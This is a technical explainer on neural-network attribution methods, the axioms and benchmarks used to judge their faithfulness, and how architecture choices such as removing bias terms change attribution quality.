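# How architecture and training choices affect the attribution of neural network decisions

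## What attribution methods compute and what makes one faithful

An attribution method explains a single output of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel, an image patch or a token of text) contributed to it. The set of scores is called an attribution, and for images it usually appears as a heatmap over the picture. Researchers have published dozens of these methods over the past decade or so. Developers mostly apply them after training, to networks that were not designed to be explained, and the results depend on both the network and the method.

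One use of attributions is to find models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural kind of image classifier, on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses very well, but for certain pictures the heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network tested on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the image borders. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a different neural network,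 trained on the same benchmark, that did rely on the source tag.

A correct attribution for the tagged horse picture has to put its score on the tag, because the tag changed the model's answer. The resulting heatmap looks wrong to a viewer who doesn't know about the tags.

### Layers, gradients and logits

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer multiplies its input by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then adds a constant called the bias term to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function called an activation function. The most common activation function in image networks is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, layer l computes φ(W_l·F_{l−1}(x) + b_l), where F_{l−1}(x) is the previous layer's output, W_l holds the weights, b_l holds the bias terms, and φ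 is the activation function.

The final layer of a classifier gives each class a logit, a raw score that a further step turns into a probability. Let f(x) be the logit of the class being explained for the input x. The gradient of f is the list of its derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative measures how fast the logit changes when that feature changes a little.

### The main families of methods

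Input×Gradient multiplies each feature by its derivative:

score_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model, gradient times input equals coefficient times value, the usual way to read such a model. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Its known weakness is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the only feature gets a score of zero.

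Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. It requires a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for missing information (often all zeros, a black image), and it averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the feature gets 2 × ½ = 1, the whole output. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for each attribution. Its results also depend on the choice of baseline. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but with the baseline (1, 0) the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are valid because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

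Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its share R_j among the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij (activation times weight):

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

The total attribution stays the same as it is passed from the output back to the input. Some variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and others favour positive contributions.

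Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which keep the spatial layout of the image in grids of activations called feature maps. It takes the last set of feature maps A^k, weights each by the average derivative α_k of the logit with respect to that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum, ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k). It then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, so the result is coarse. Its values do not add up to the output.

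Perturbation methods don't use gradients. Occlusion covers a patch p with a neutral value and records the drop in output, f(x) − f(x without p). RISE covers random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. Both need many forward passes. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the output can also fall simply because the partly covered images are unlike the training data.

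These methods often disagree. In a comparison of six of them on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Three axioms

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to compare against, so Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging methods by provable properties, three of which matter most here.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. Sensitivity requires that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Completeness implies sensitivity because no other feature can account for the difference in output. Input×Gradient violates both, as the saturated example showed.

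Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, however their layers are arranged. Gradients have this property, and so does Integrated Gradients. LRP does not. The counterexample consists of two tiny networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output on every input and differ only in which layer contains the bias term −1. At x = (3, 1) both output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The LRP rule above gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. One bias term is therefore enough to break implementation invariance for the basic LRP rule, although Sarpong and Commey count LRP's standard rules as implementation-invariant on certain architectures.

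Architecture can still matter to attribution under this axiom, which compares only networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the axiom as a demand that attributions ignore every detail of the implementation. But a developer who changes the architecture and trains again nearly always ends up with a different function, and some functions are much easier to summarise in one score per feature than others.

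The axioms are also weaker than they look. A method that assigned the entire difference f(x) − f(x′) to the top-left pixel of every image would satisfy completeness.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability and localisation

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the network used, whereas plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that research routinely confuses the two. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings and human-drawn labels as tests of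 faithfulness, because a person who could tell which features the network used would not need the explanation.

The remaining evidence for faithfulness is indirect. One source is a model with a planted shortcut. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students shown its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing explanations. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment is informative about faithfulness only because its designers knew that the classifier relied on snow. For ordinary networks, the usual evidence is a deletion test, which removes parts of the input and checks whether removing the highest-scoring parts lowers the output most. Such proxies rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding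 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their results still vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, since any summary loses information, and that researchers should instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. A network that gives similar answers to similar inputs presumably reaches them in a similar way, so large changes in the scores are suspect. But this assumption can fail, because a network can switch cues between two nearly identical images. Stability is also not enough on its own, since a heatmap that was the same for every image would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

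Localisation is the share of positive attribution that falls on the region containing the class, such as a box drawn around a dog. It is easy to compute, and pointing games, which check whether the highest score falls in the right place, are a version of it. It measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object, and often the network doesn't. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. More recent networks also rely on context. *UNBOX* (2026) reports classifiers that recognise the class "space bar" from any scene of typing, whether or not the key is visible. A faithful attribution for such a network would score poorly on localisation.

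This complicates comparisons between networks. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the training method substantially affects how much image models with the same architecture rely on watermarks and backgrounds. So when a new training method moves the heatmap onto the object, the attribution may have become more faithful, or the network may have started to use the object. The second is a welcome change in the network's behaviour, but it doesn't improve the quality of the explanation.

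### A ReLU network is affine around each input

For networks with ReLU activations there is an exact formula that shows what a gradient captures and what it leaves out. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v·ReLU(Ax + c) + d, where A and v are weights and c and d are bias terms. For a given x, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Record this pattern in a diagonal matrix D(x), with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then ReLU(Ax + c) equals D(x)(Ax + c), and

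f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), with W(x) = v·D(x)A and b(x) = v·D(x)c + d

A small enough change in x does not alter the on-off pattern, unless some unit is exactly at its threshold. W(x) and b(x) are therefore constant near x, where the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) with gradient W(x). The same argument applies layer by layer to deeper networks, so a ReLU network is piecewise affine.

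Input×Gradient is thus the term W(x)x, split up by feature. Its scores sum to f(x) − b(x), so no feature receives any of b(x). In the saturated example, the slope at x = 2 is 0 and b(x) is 1, so b(x) accounts for the entire output and the input gets a score of 0. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed that b(x) is a sum over the network's bias terms, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. They counted the running averages stored in normalization layers as bias terms, and observed that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit ones. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the decomposition numerically and found an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

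Integrated Gradients avoids b(x) by averaging gradients over all the pieces between baseline and input, but its scores then depend on pieces other than the one the input lies on. Take a function that equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both features exceed 1 and x₁ + 3x₂ when neither does. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns (10, 6) at (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips even though both points lie on the same piece, where the first feature has three times the weight of the second. Srinivas and Fleuret, who give this example, prove that for piecewise linear functions in general, no attribution with one score per feature can both account for the full output and depend only on the piece that the input lies on.

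How much this conflict matters depends on the network. If the gradient stays the same from the baseline to the input, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree and the conflict disappears. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proved that this happens in networks without bias terms. If b(x) is large, or if W(x) changes abruptly from one image to the next, gradient-based scores will be incomplete or unstable whichever formula is used. Perturbation methods also depend on the network, because they work only as well as it handles missing patches. Developers at least partly control all of these properties when they choose an architecture and a training procedure.

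The identity does not hold in this form for the transformers behind language models. Their normalization, attention and gated activations multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so gradient times input no longer reproduces the output, even without bias terms. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) recovers a linear form by treating one factor in each product as a constant when taking the derivative. For models of up to 70 billion parameters, multiplying the resulting matrices by the input reproduces the output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision. This holds only at the exact input, not at nearby inputs. The matrices also differ from the true gradient. Because the attention weights are held constant, a token that matters only through its effect on them gets no credit for that effect.

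### Post-hoc attribution and networks built to explain themselves

All the methods above are post-hoc when applied to a finished network that was not designed to supply an attribution. The alternative is to build the network so that its computation also provides an attribution. For example, B-cos networks have layers that make the output exactly W(x)x, with no b(x) term, and BagNets score small patches of the image separately and add up the results. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) compared 23 attribution methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. B-cos networks and BagNets gave more faithful attributions than standard networks did. Faithfulness also shifted consistently with changes in design among standard networks.

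Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a built-in explanation without testing it, and give attention weights as an example. These weights set how much a network draws on each token, and many researchers treated them as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. Sundararajan and colleagues had already cautioned that a token can also influence the output by routes that bypass attention. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations from self-explaining networks to undergo the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc ones.

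## How attribution quality is compared across different networks

Two attribution methods applied to the same network explain the same function, so a test can compare them directly. Comparing attributions across two networks is harder because the networks compute different functions, differ in how confident their outputs are, and react differently to damaged images. Any of these differences can change a test score even when the attributions are equally faithful.

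### Incremental deletion

Incremental deletion, a very common deletion test, removes pixels or patches step by step in order of their attribution scores and tracks the output for the class. The output should fall quickly if the highest-scoring pixels are removed first, and stay high for a long time if the lowest-scoring ones are. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, deletes up to 90% of the pixels, starting with the least relevant, and records the probability of the class at 128 levels. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

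This score depends on the network's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a network choosing between two classes might give the correct one a logit of 4 and the other a logit of 0. Deleting the most relevant pixels lowers the 4 to 2, and deleting more lowers it to 1. The probability of the correct class goes from 98% to 88% to 73%, an average of 86%. A second network always outputs half the first network's logits, so its probabilities are 88%, 73% and 62%, an average of 74%. The two networks always choose the same class, and Input×Gradient ranks their pixels identically, because halving a function halves all of its derivatives. But the second network's average is lower, so it seems to have better attributions. Some researchers limit the problem by testing only the 250 images that a network classifies correctly with the most confidence. Hesse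 and colleagues object that these images may not be representative.

Deletion tests also have the same weakness as perturbation methods, because both use partly covered images, which are unlike the training data. Hesse and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, that classified 76.1% of intact photographs correctly. When they blanked the most harmful of 16 patches in each photograph, accuracy fell to 41.9%. After they trained the network further on images with blank patches, its accuracy on the damaged photographs rose to 54.0%. About 12 points of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with blank patches, not from the information the patch hid. The same training recovered 12.6 points for the smaller ResNet-18 but only 4.1 for a B-cos network, so the error differs between networks and doesn't cancel out when they are compared.

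Researchers who use deletion curves know about this problem. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) acknowledges that deletion may take images outside the training distribution, so it also reports localisation.

### ROAR and the leaking mask

ROAR ("remove and retrain") retrains the network because deleting pixels produces images unlike those it was trained on. For each attribution method, the tester deletes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall means that the method found more of the important pixels.

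ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, which differ for each attribution method. It also takes a lot of compute, since comparing eight methods at five levels of deletion requires 40 training runs. In addition, the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so the method scores poorly even though it marked the right pixels.

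A later test, ROAD, skips the retraining and hides the deletion by filling the removed pixels with noisy values estimated from the surrounding ones. Duan, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* that the filled-in values can also affect the prediction. To check whether deletion tests rank methods in the same order on different networks, they ranked eight attribution methods on three convolutional networks. They compared the networks in pairs, on three datasets and with both orders of deletion, and the two rankings agreed strongly (a rank correlation above 0.8) in only 2 of 18 comparisons. They also compared ROAD's rankings across four combinations of network, dataset and deletion order, and no two agreed strongly.

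### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) so that scores from different networks would be comparable. It works as follows:

1. Divide every image into a 4×4 grid of 16 patches.
2. Take a trained network and fine-tune it for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). In a random half of the training images, replace one randomly chosen patch with zeros.
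3. For each test image, compute the logit of the correct class for the intact image and again with each patch blanked in turn. The drop in the logit is the importance of that patch.
4. Add up the attribution scores inside each patch.
5. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test images.

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 on average if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of patches and d is the difference between a patch's two ranks.

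In an invented example with four patches, the intact image has a logit of 10. Blanking patch D raises the logit slightly because D contains evidence for another class.

| Patch | Logit with patch blanked | Drop (rank) | Attribution sum (rank) | Absolute attribution (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 (1) | 3.0 (1) | 3.0 (1) |
| B | 9 | 1 (3) | 1.5 (2) | 1.5 (3) |
| C | 8 | 2 (2) | 1.2 (3) | 1.2 (4) |
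| D | 10.5 | −0.5 (4) | −2.0 (4) | 2.0 (2) |

The attribution swaps B and C, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Many heatmaps show absolute values, which discard the sign. If all pixels within a patch have the same sign, taking absolute values here moves D from last place to second, which raises Σd² to 8 and lowers the correlation to 0.2.

Doubling every logit would double every drop without changing the ranks, so the calibration problem disappears. Fine-tuning trains the network on images with blank patches, so these are no longer unfamiliar inputs. The ratio of intact images to images with one particular patch missing is the same in training as in the test. The patch is chosen at random, so its position carries no information about the class. All attribution methods also use the same fine-tuned network.

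Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 takes about seven hours of extra training, and the score describes the fine-tuned copy instead of the original. For most networks, the copy seems close enough to the original. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose by 0.8 points, and the probabilities it gave the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network. BagNet-33 gained 4.2 points of accuracy, which suggests that the extra training changed it more.

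### What IDSDS found

Hesse and colleagues evaluated the same attributions with incremental deletion and with single deletion without fine-tuning. Higher scores are better in every column. All rows are for ResNet-50 except the last two, which are for other networks and use their built-in attributions.

| Attribution | Incremental deletion | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
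| Input×Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.273 | 0.209 | 0.125 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | – | – | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 | – | – | 0.797 |

The uniform baseline, which is random noise, did better than the zero baseline, which is black, even though the test blanks patches with zeros. Grad-CAM did best in both tests that use unfamiliar images, but fell behind Integrated Gradients once the network had learned to handle blank patches.

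Even the best score for the ordinary ResNet-50 is low, at 0.255. An attribution with that score only weakly indicates which patches matter more than others. B-cos scores modestly higher, and BagNet-33, the least accurate network in the comparison, scores much higher.

Absolute attribution values did better than signed ones in incremental deletion, as earlier studies had reported, but taking absolute values halved the best method's score in IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the usual practice in incremental deletion of computing the attribution once, for the intact image, and still using it after most of the image has been deleted. When they recomputed the attribution after every deletion, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients scored best.

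An attribution method's ranking can depend heavily on how the test is set up. Input×Gradient came first of eight methods when Duan and colleagues combined the rankings from 26 incremental-deletion tests, but last of 19 in the incremental-deletion test that Hesse and colleagues ran on ResNet-50.

IDSDS ranks methods similarly under different settings. The ranking with 16 patches correlates at 0.93 with the ranking for 4 patches and at 0.9 with the ranking for 64, although with 64 patches most methods score between 0 and 0.06 and are hard to tell apart. Replacing the zeros with random noise, both in fine-tuning and in the test, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.99 with the original, and blurring gave 0.96. Five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds had correlations of 0.996 or higher. These checks make it unlikely that the results are due to the particular settings chosen, but they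 can't establish that single deletion is the right thing to measure.

Other researchers have since adopted IDSDS and the idea behind it. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses the score on three architectures, but only with images that each network classifies correctly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its definition of faithfulness requires that attribution scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a word, and that the model was trained with such interventions.

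### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses computer-generated birds, so the same scene can be rendered again without the beak or the tail. This is less crude than covering part of a photograph with a blank square. The dataset has 50 invented species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Half of the training images lack some randomly chosen parts, so a missing part is not unusual for the network.

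The benchmark applies six tests to 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The single deletion test measures how well the attribution on each part correlates with the drop in the logit when that part is removed. The correlation is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship. The preservation check keeps only the parts that the explanation marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The deletion check removes those parts and counts how often the prediction changes. The other three tests check whether the marked parts are enough to identify the species, whether the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts, and whether it highlights different parts for different classes.

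| Network and explanation | Single deletion | Preservation | Deletion check | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16, LRP adapted to transformers | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
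| ViT-B/16, RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which relates image patches to one another through attention. BagNet has the highest overall score here too, but its lead is much smaller than under IDSDS, and RISE on the vision transformer scores higher at single deletion. The setting is considerably easier than ImageNet because there are only five parts to rank and most of the networks classify the birds almost perfectly.

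### Does single deletion favour networks that add up patches?

BagNets have an advantage in a test that deletes one patch at a time because they add up separate patch scores. Suppose a network computes f(x) = Σ_p s(x_p), where the score s(x_p) depends only on patch p. Blanking patch p lowers the logit by s(x_p) − s(0). Since s(0) is the same for every patch, the drops have the same order as the scores, and the network gets a perfect IDSDS of 1. BagNet-33 falls a little short of this ideal because it scores overlapping windows 33 pixels wide, many of which straddle the borders of the test's larger patches.

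A network that combines patches non-additively can score badly even when its attribution is reasonable. For example, an image might have one dog in patch A, another in patch B, a collar in patch C and empty sky in patch D. The network gives 10 points if it finds at least one dog and 1 point for the collar, so the logit is 11. Splitting the credit equally between the dogs gives attribution scores of 5, 5, 1 and 0. Blanking one dog doesn't change the logit because the other is still there, so blanking each patch in turn lowers the logit by 0, 0, 1 and 0. The Spearman correlation between the attribution scores and these drops is −0.27. An additive network that gave 5 points for each dog and 1 for the collar would have the same logit and attribution, but its correlation would be 1.

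Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that IDSDS ignores combinations of patches. They argue that the only exact explanation is the network itself, so any useful explanation must simplify, and no single level of simplicity is correct. All deletion tests make an assumption of this kind. In the FunnyBirds paper, they add that an attribution scores each feature separately, so testing it on combinations makes little sense yet.

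I find this convincing as a defence of single deletion on one network, where every method faces the same simplification.

IDSDS is a weaker measure for comparisons across networks, because its simplification fits some networks better than others. A BagNet's high IDSDS shows that one score per patch describes its behaviour well, which is what a developer of an explainable network wants. But IDSDS doesn't measure how well attributions predict the effect of removing several patches together. The FunnyBirds checks that remove groups of parts are relevant here, and BagNet and Grad-CAM on VGG-16 both do well on them, with about equal results. The gap between 0.797 and 0.255 therefore probably overstates how much more faithful BagNet's attributions are in general.

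### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game compares networks without deleting anything. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, describe a version that joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid. The network processes the whole grid, and the attribution method explains the logit of one of the four classes. The score is localisation, with cell i as the region:

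L_i = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in all cells)

If the four cells receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of attribution and the first cell shows the class, the score is 0.6. Spreading the attribution evenly gives 0.25. A cell includes the object's original background, unlike a box drawn around the object, so if a network recognises boats by the water, attribution to the water in the boat's cell still counts towards the score.

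The game relies on the other three cells containing no evidence for the class. To make this likely, the testers use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. The assumption still sometimes fails. In one grid with two dog breeds, features of one dog affected the logit for the other's breed, so a faithful attribution would have lost points. Grids are also unusual inputs for a network trained on single photographs, as Hesse and colleagues note.

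Rao and colleagues built a stricter test, DiFull, which processes each cell separately and gives it its own classifier. A cell's logit cannot depend on the other cells, so any attribution to them must be wrong. When two opposite corners contained the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have affected the output. Gradient-based methods passed almost perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero.

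They also found that many comparisons are unfair because methods explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM usually covers only the short stretch from the last convolutional layer to the output, while Integrated Gradients goes back to the pixels. When both covered only that short stretch, they localised about equally well across seven convolutional networks.

### Comparisons from 2026

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, including ResNet-50 and several kinds of transformer. They ranked the methods by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. Between pairs of networks, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35. The measure is also very easy to do well on, because a randomly chosen point lands in the box about 61% of the time. On one transformer,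 Grad-CAM got a perfect score although only 51% of its attribution lay on the object itself.

The main faithfulness test used by Nishankar and colleagues could not separate the methods. It deletes random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and correlates the change in output with the attribution on those pixels. The average for every combination of method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. Deleting so few scattered pixels may change the output too little. Nishankar and colleagues also used absolute attributions, which did badly under IDSDS. Their networks ranged from 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may account for some of the differences.

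Under IDSDS, by contrast, Hesse and colleagues found fairly similar rankings on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. Familiarity with missing parts probably doesn't fully explain this, because the order of methods changed between networks in FunnyBirds too. It is safer to judge a design by many attribution methods, as Hesse and colleagues do when they compare architectures. They count a change as an improvement only if most methods score higher. *NObSP* (2026) likewise reports several measures, on the grounds that none is neutral between families of attribution methods.

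Outside image recognition, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compared six networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. The study used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. The test altered the data of the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the network's next choice changed. With plain gradients, the choice changed in about 46 to 52% of steps, depending on the network. Averaged over the six networks, the results for the three methods were within 2 percentage points of one another.

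Yet the methods attributed the networks' decisions to different features. For networks with a standard attention encoder, gradients put about 60% of the attribution on vehicle capacity and customer demand, whereas Integrated Gradients put the largest share, over 40%, on delivery time windows. The test alters whole customers, so it can't show whether a customer mattered because of its demand or its time window, and the methods could score equally even if one of them identified the wrong features.

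Afifi also repeated the test on untrained networks with random weights. With the attention encoder, the choice still changed in 27% of steps, compared with 47% after training. With an encoder built around the graph of customers and roads, it changed in 12% of steps before training and 49% after. The trained networks have almost the same raw score, but much more of the attention network's score comes from its architecture rather than from training.

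## Bias terms

Input×Gradient leaves out b(x), the part of a ReLU network's output that comes from its bias terms. This can change which feature looks most important. Take a network with two features:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ − 2) + ReLU(x₂)

At x = (1, 2) the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 2, so F is 3. Both units are on, so the gradient is (3, 1) and the Input×Gradient scores are (3, 2). The scores add up to 5 instead of 3 because they leave out the bias of −2.

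Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline follows the points (α, 2α) as α runs from 0 to 1. The first unit stays off until 3α exceeds 2, so its slope of 3 applies only on the last third of the path, and x₁ gets an attribution of 3 × ⅓ = 1. The second unit is on along the whole path, so x₂ gets 2. Deletion gives the same values, since setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2. Input×Gradient therefore ranks the two features in the wrong order.

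| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Drop in output after deletion | 1, 2 | 3, 2 |

Without the bias, all three agree. The Input×Gradient scores are the same in both columns, but the function now depends on x₁ as much as the gradient indicates. Removing the bias therefore produces a different network that is easier to explain, without improving the explanation of the original network.

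### Why Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients agree without biases

Hesse and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two methods agree for a broad class of networks they call nonnegatively homogeneous. In such a network, F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0, so doubling the input doubles the output.

A layer without a bias term computes

F_l(x) = ψ_l(φ_l(W_l · F_{l−1}(x)))

where φ_l is the activation function and ψ_l is an optional pooling step, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with one, such as their maximum or average. Multiply the layer's input by a positive α. The matrix product is linear, so it grows by the factor α. ReLU passes the factor on because a positive factor never changes the sign of a number, and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them, does so for the same reason. Average pooling is linear, and in max pooling the largest entry remains the largest.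 Skip connections, which add the output of an earlier layer to a later one, are linear too. Every layer therefore multiplies its output by α, and so does the whole network. A bias term would break the chain, since W(αz) + b differs from α(Wz + b) unless α is 1 or b is 0.

Now let g_i(x) be the derivative of F with respect to feature i at the point x. Differentiating both sides of F(αx) = αF(x) gives α·g_i(αx) = α·g_i(x), and dividing by α gives g_i(αx) = g_i(x). The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to x, apart from zero itself, and averaging it along the line changes nothing:

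score_i = x_i · ∫₀¹ g_i(αx) dα = x_i · g_i(x)

The left side is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and the right side is Input×Gradient. One forward and one backward pass give the exact integral, whereas Hesse and colleagues needed about 128 gradient evaluations to approximate it on an ordinary network. Input×Gradient also now satisfies completeness, and since F(0) is 0, its scores add up to the logit. The result also holds, up to a constant factor, for networks whose output grows with a higher power of α, such as some polynomial networks.

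### What removing biases costs in accuracy

Hesse and colleagues trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network), VGG-16 and a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with and without biases. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class has one of the five highest logits. To measure how far Input×Gradient lay from Integrated Gradients, they divided the difference between the two scores for each feature by the size of the Integrated Gradients score, then averaged the results.

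| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Distance with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

In the regular networks, the two methods typically differed by nearly the size of the score. In the networks without biases, they were almost identical, and the small remaining differences come from approximating the integral.

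The loss of accuracy, which Hesse and colleagues call marginal, is small for VGG-16, but the ResNet-50's top-5 error rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of almost a fifth. Their later benchmark also reports top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest logit, for a ResNet-50 without batch normalization: 75.81% with biases and 73.51% without. This loss of 2.3 points is larger than the 1.3 points that an ordinary ResNet gains by going from 50 to 101 layers. The 2021 experiment also used a ResNet-50 without batch normalization, because the averages that batch normalization stores act as hidden biases.

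Removing the biases barely reduced the performance of a small network that used 118 attributes from medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. Hesse and colleagues suspect that networks learn some kind of averaging across a layer that compensates for the missing biases, but they haven't tested this. They advise developers to check the effect on their own network before removing biases.

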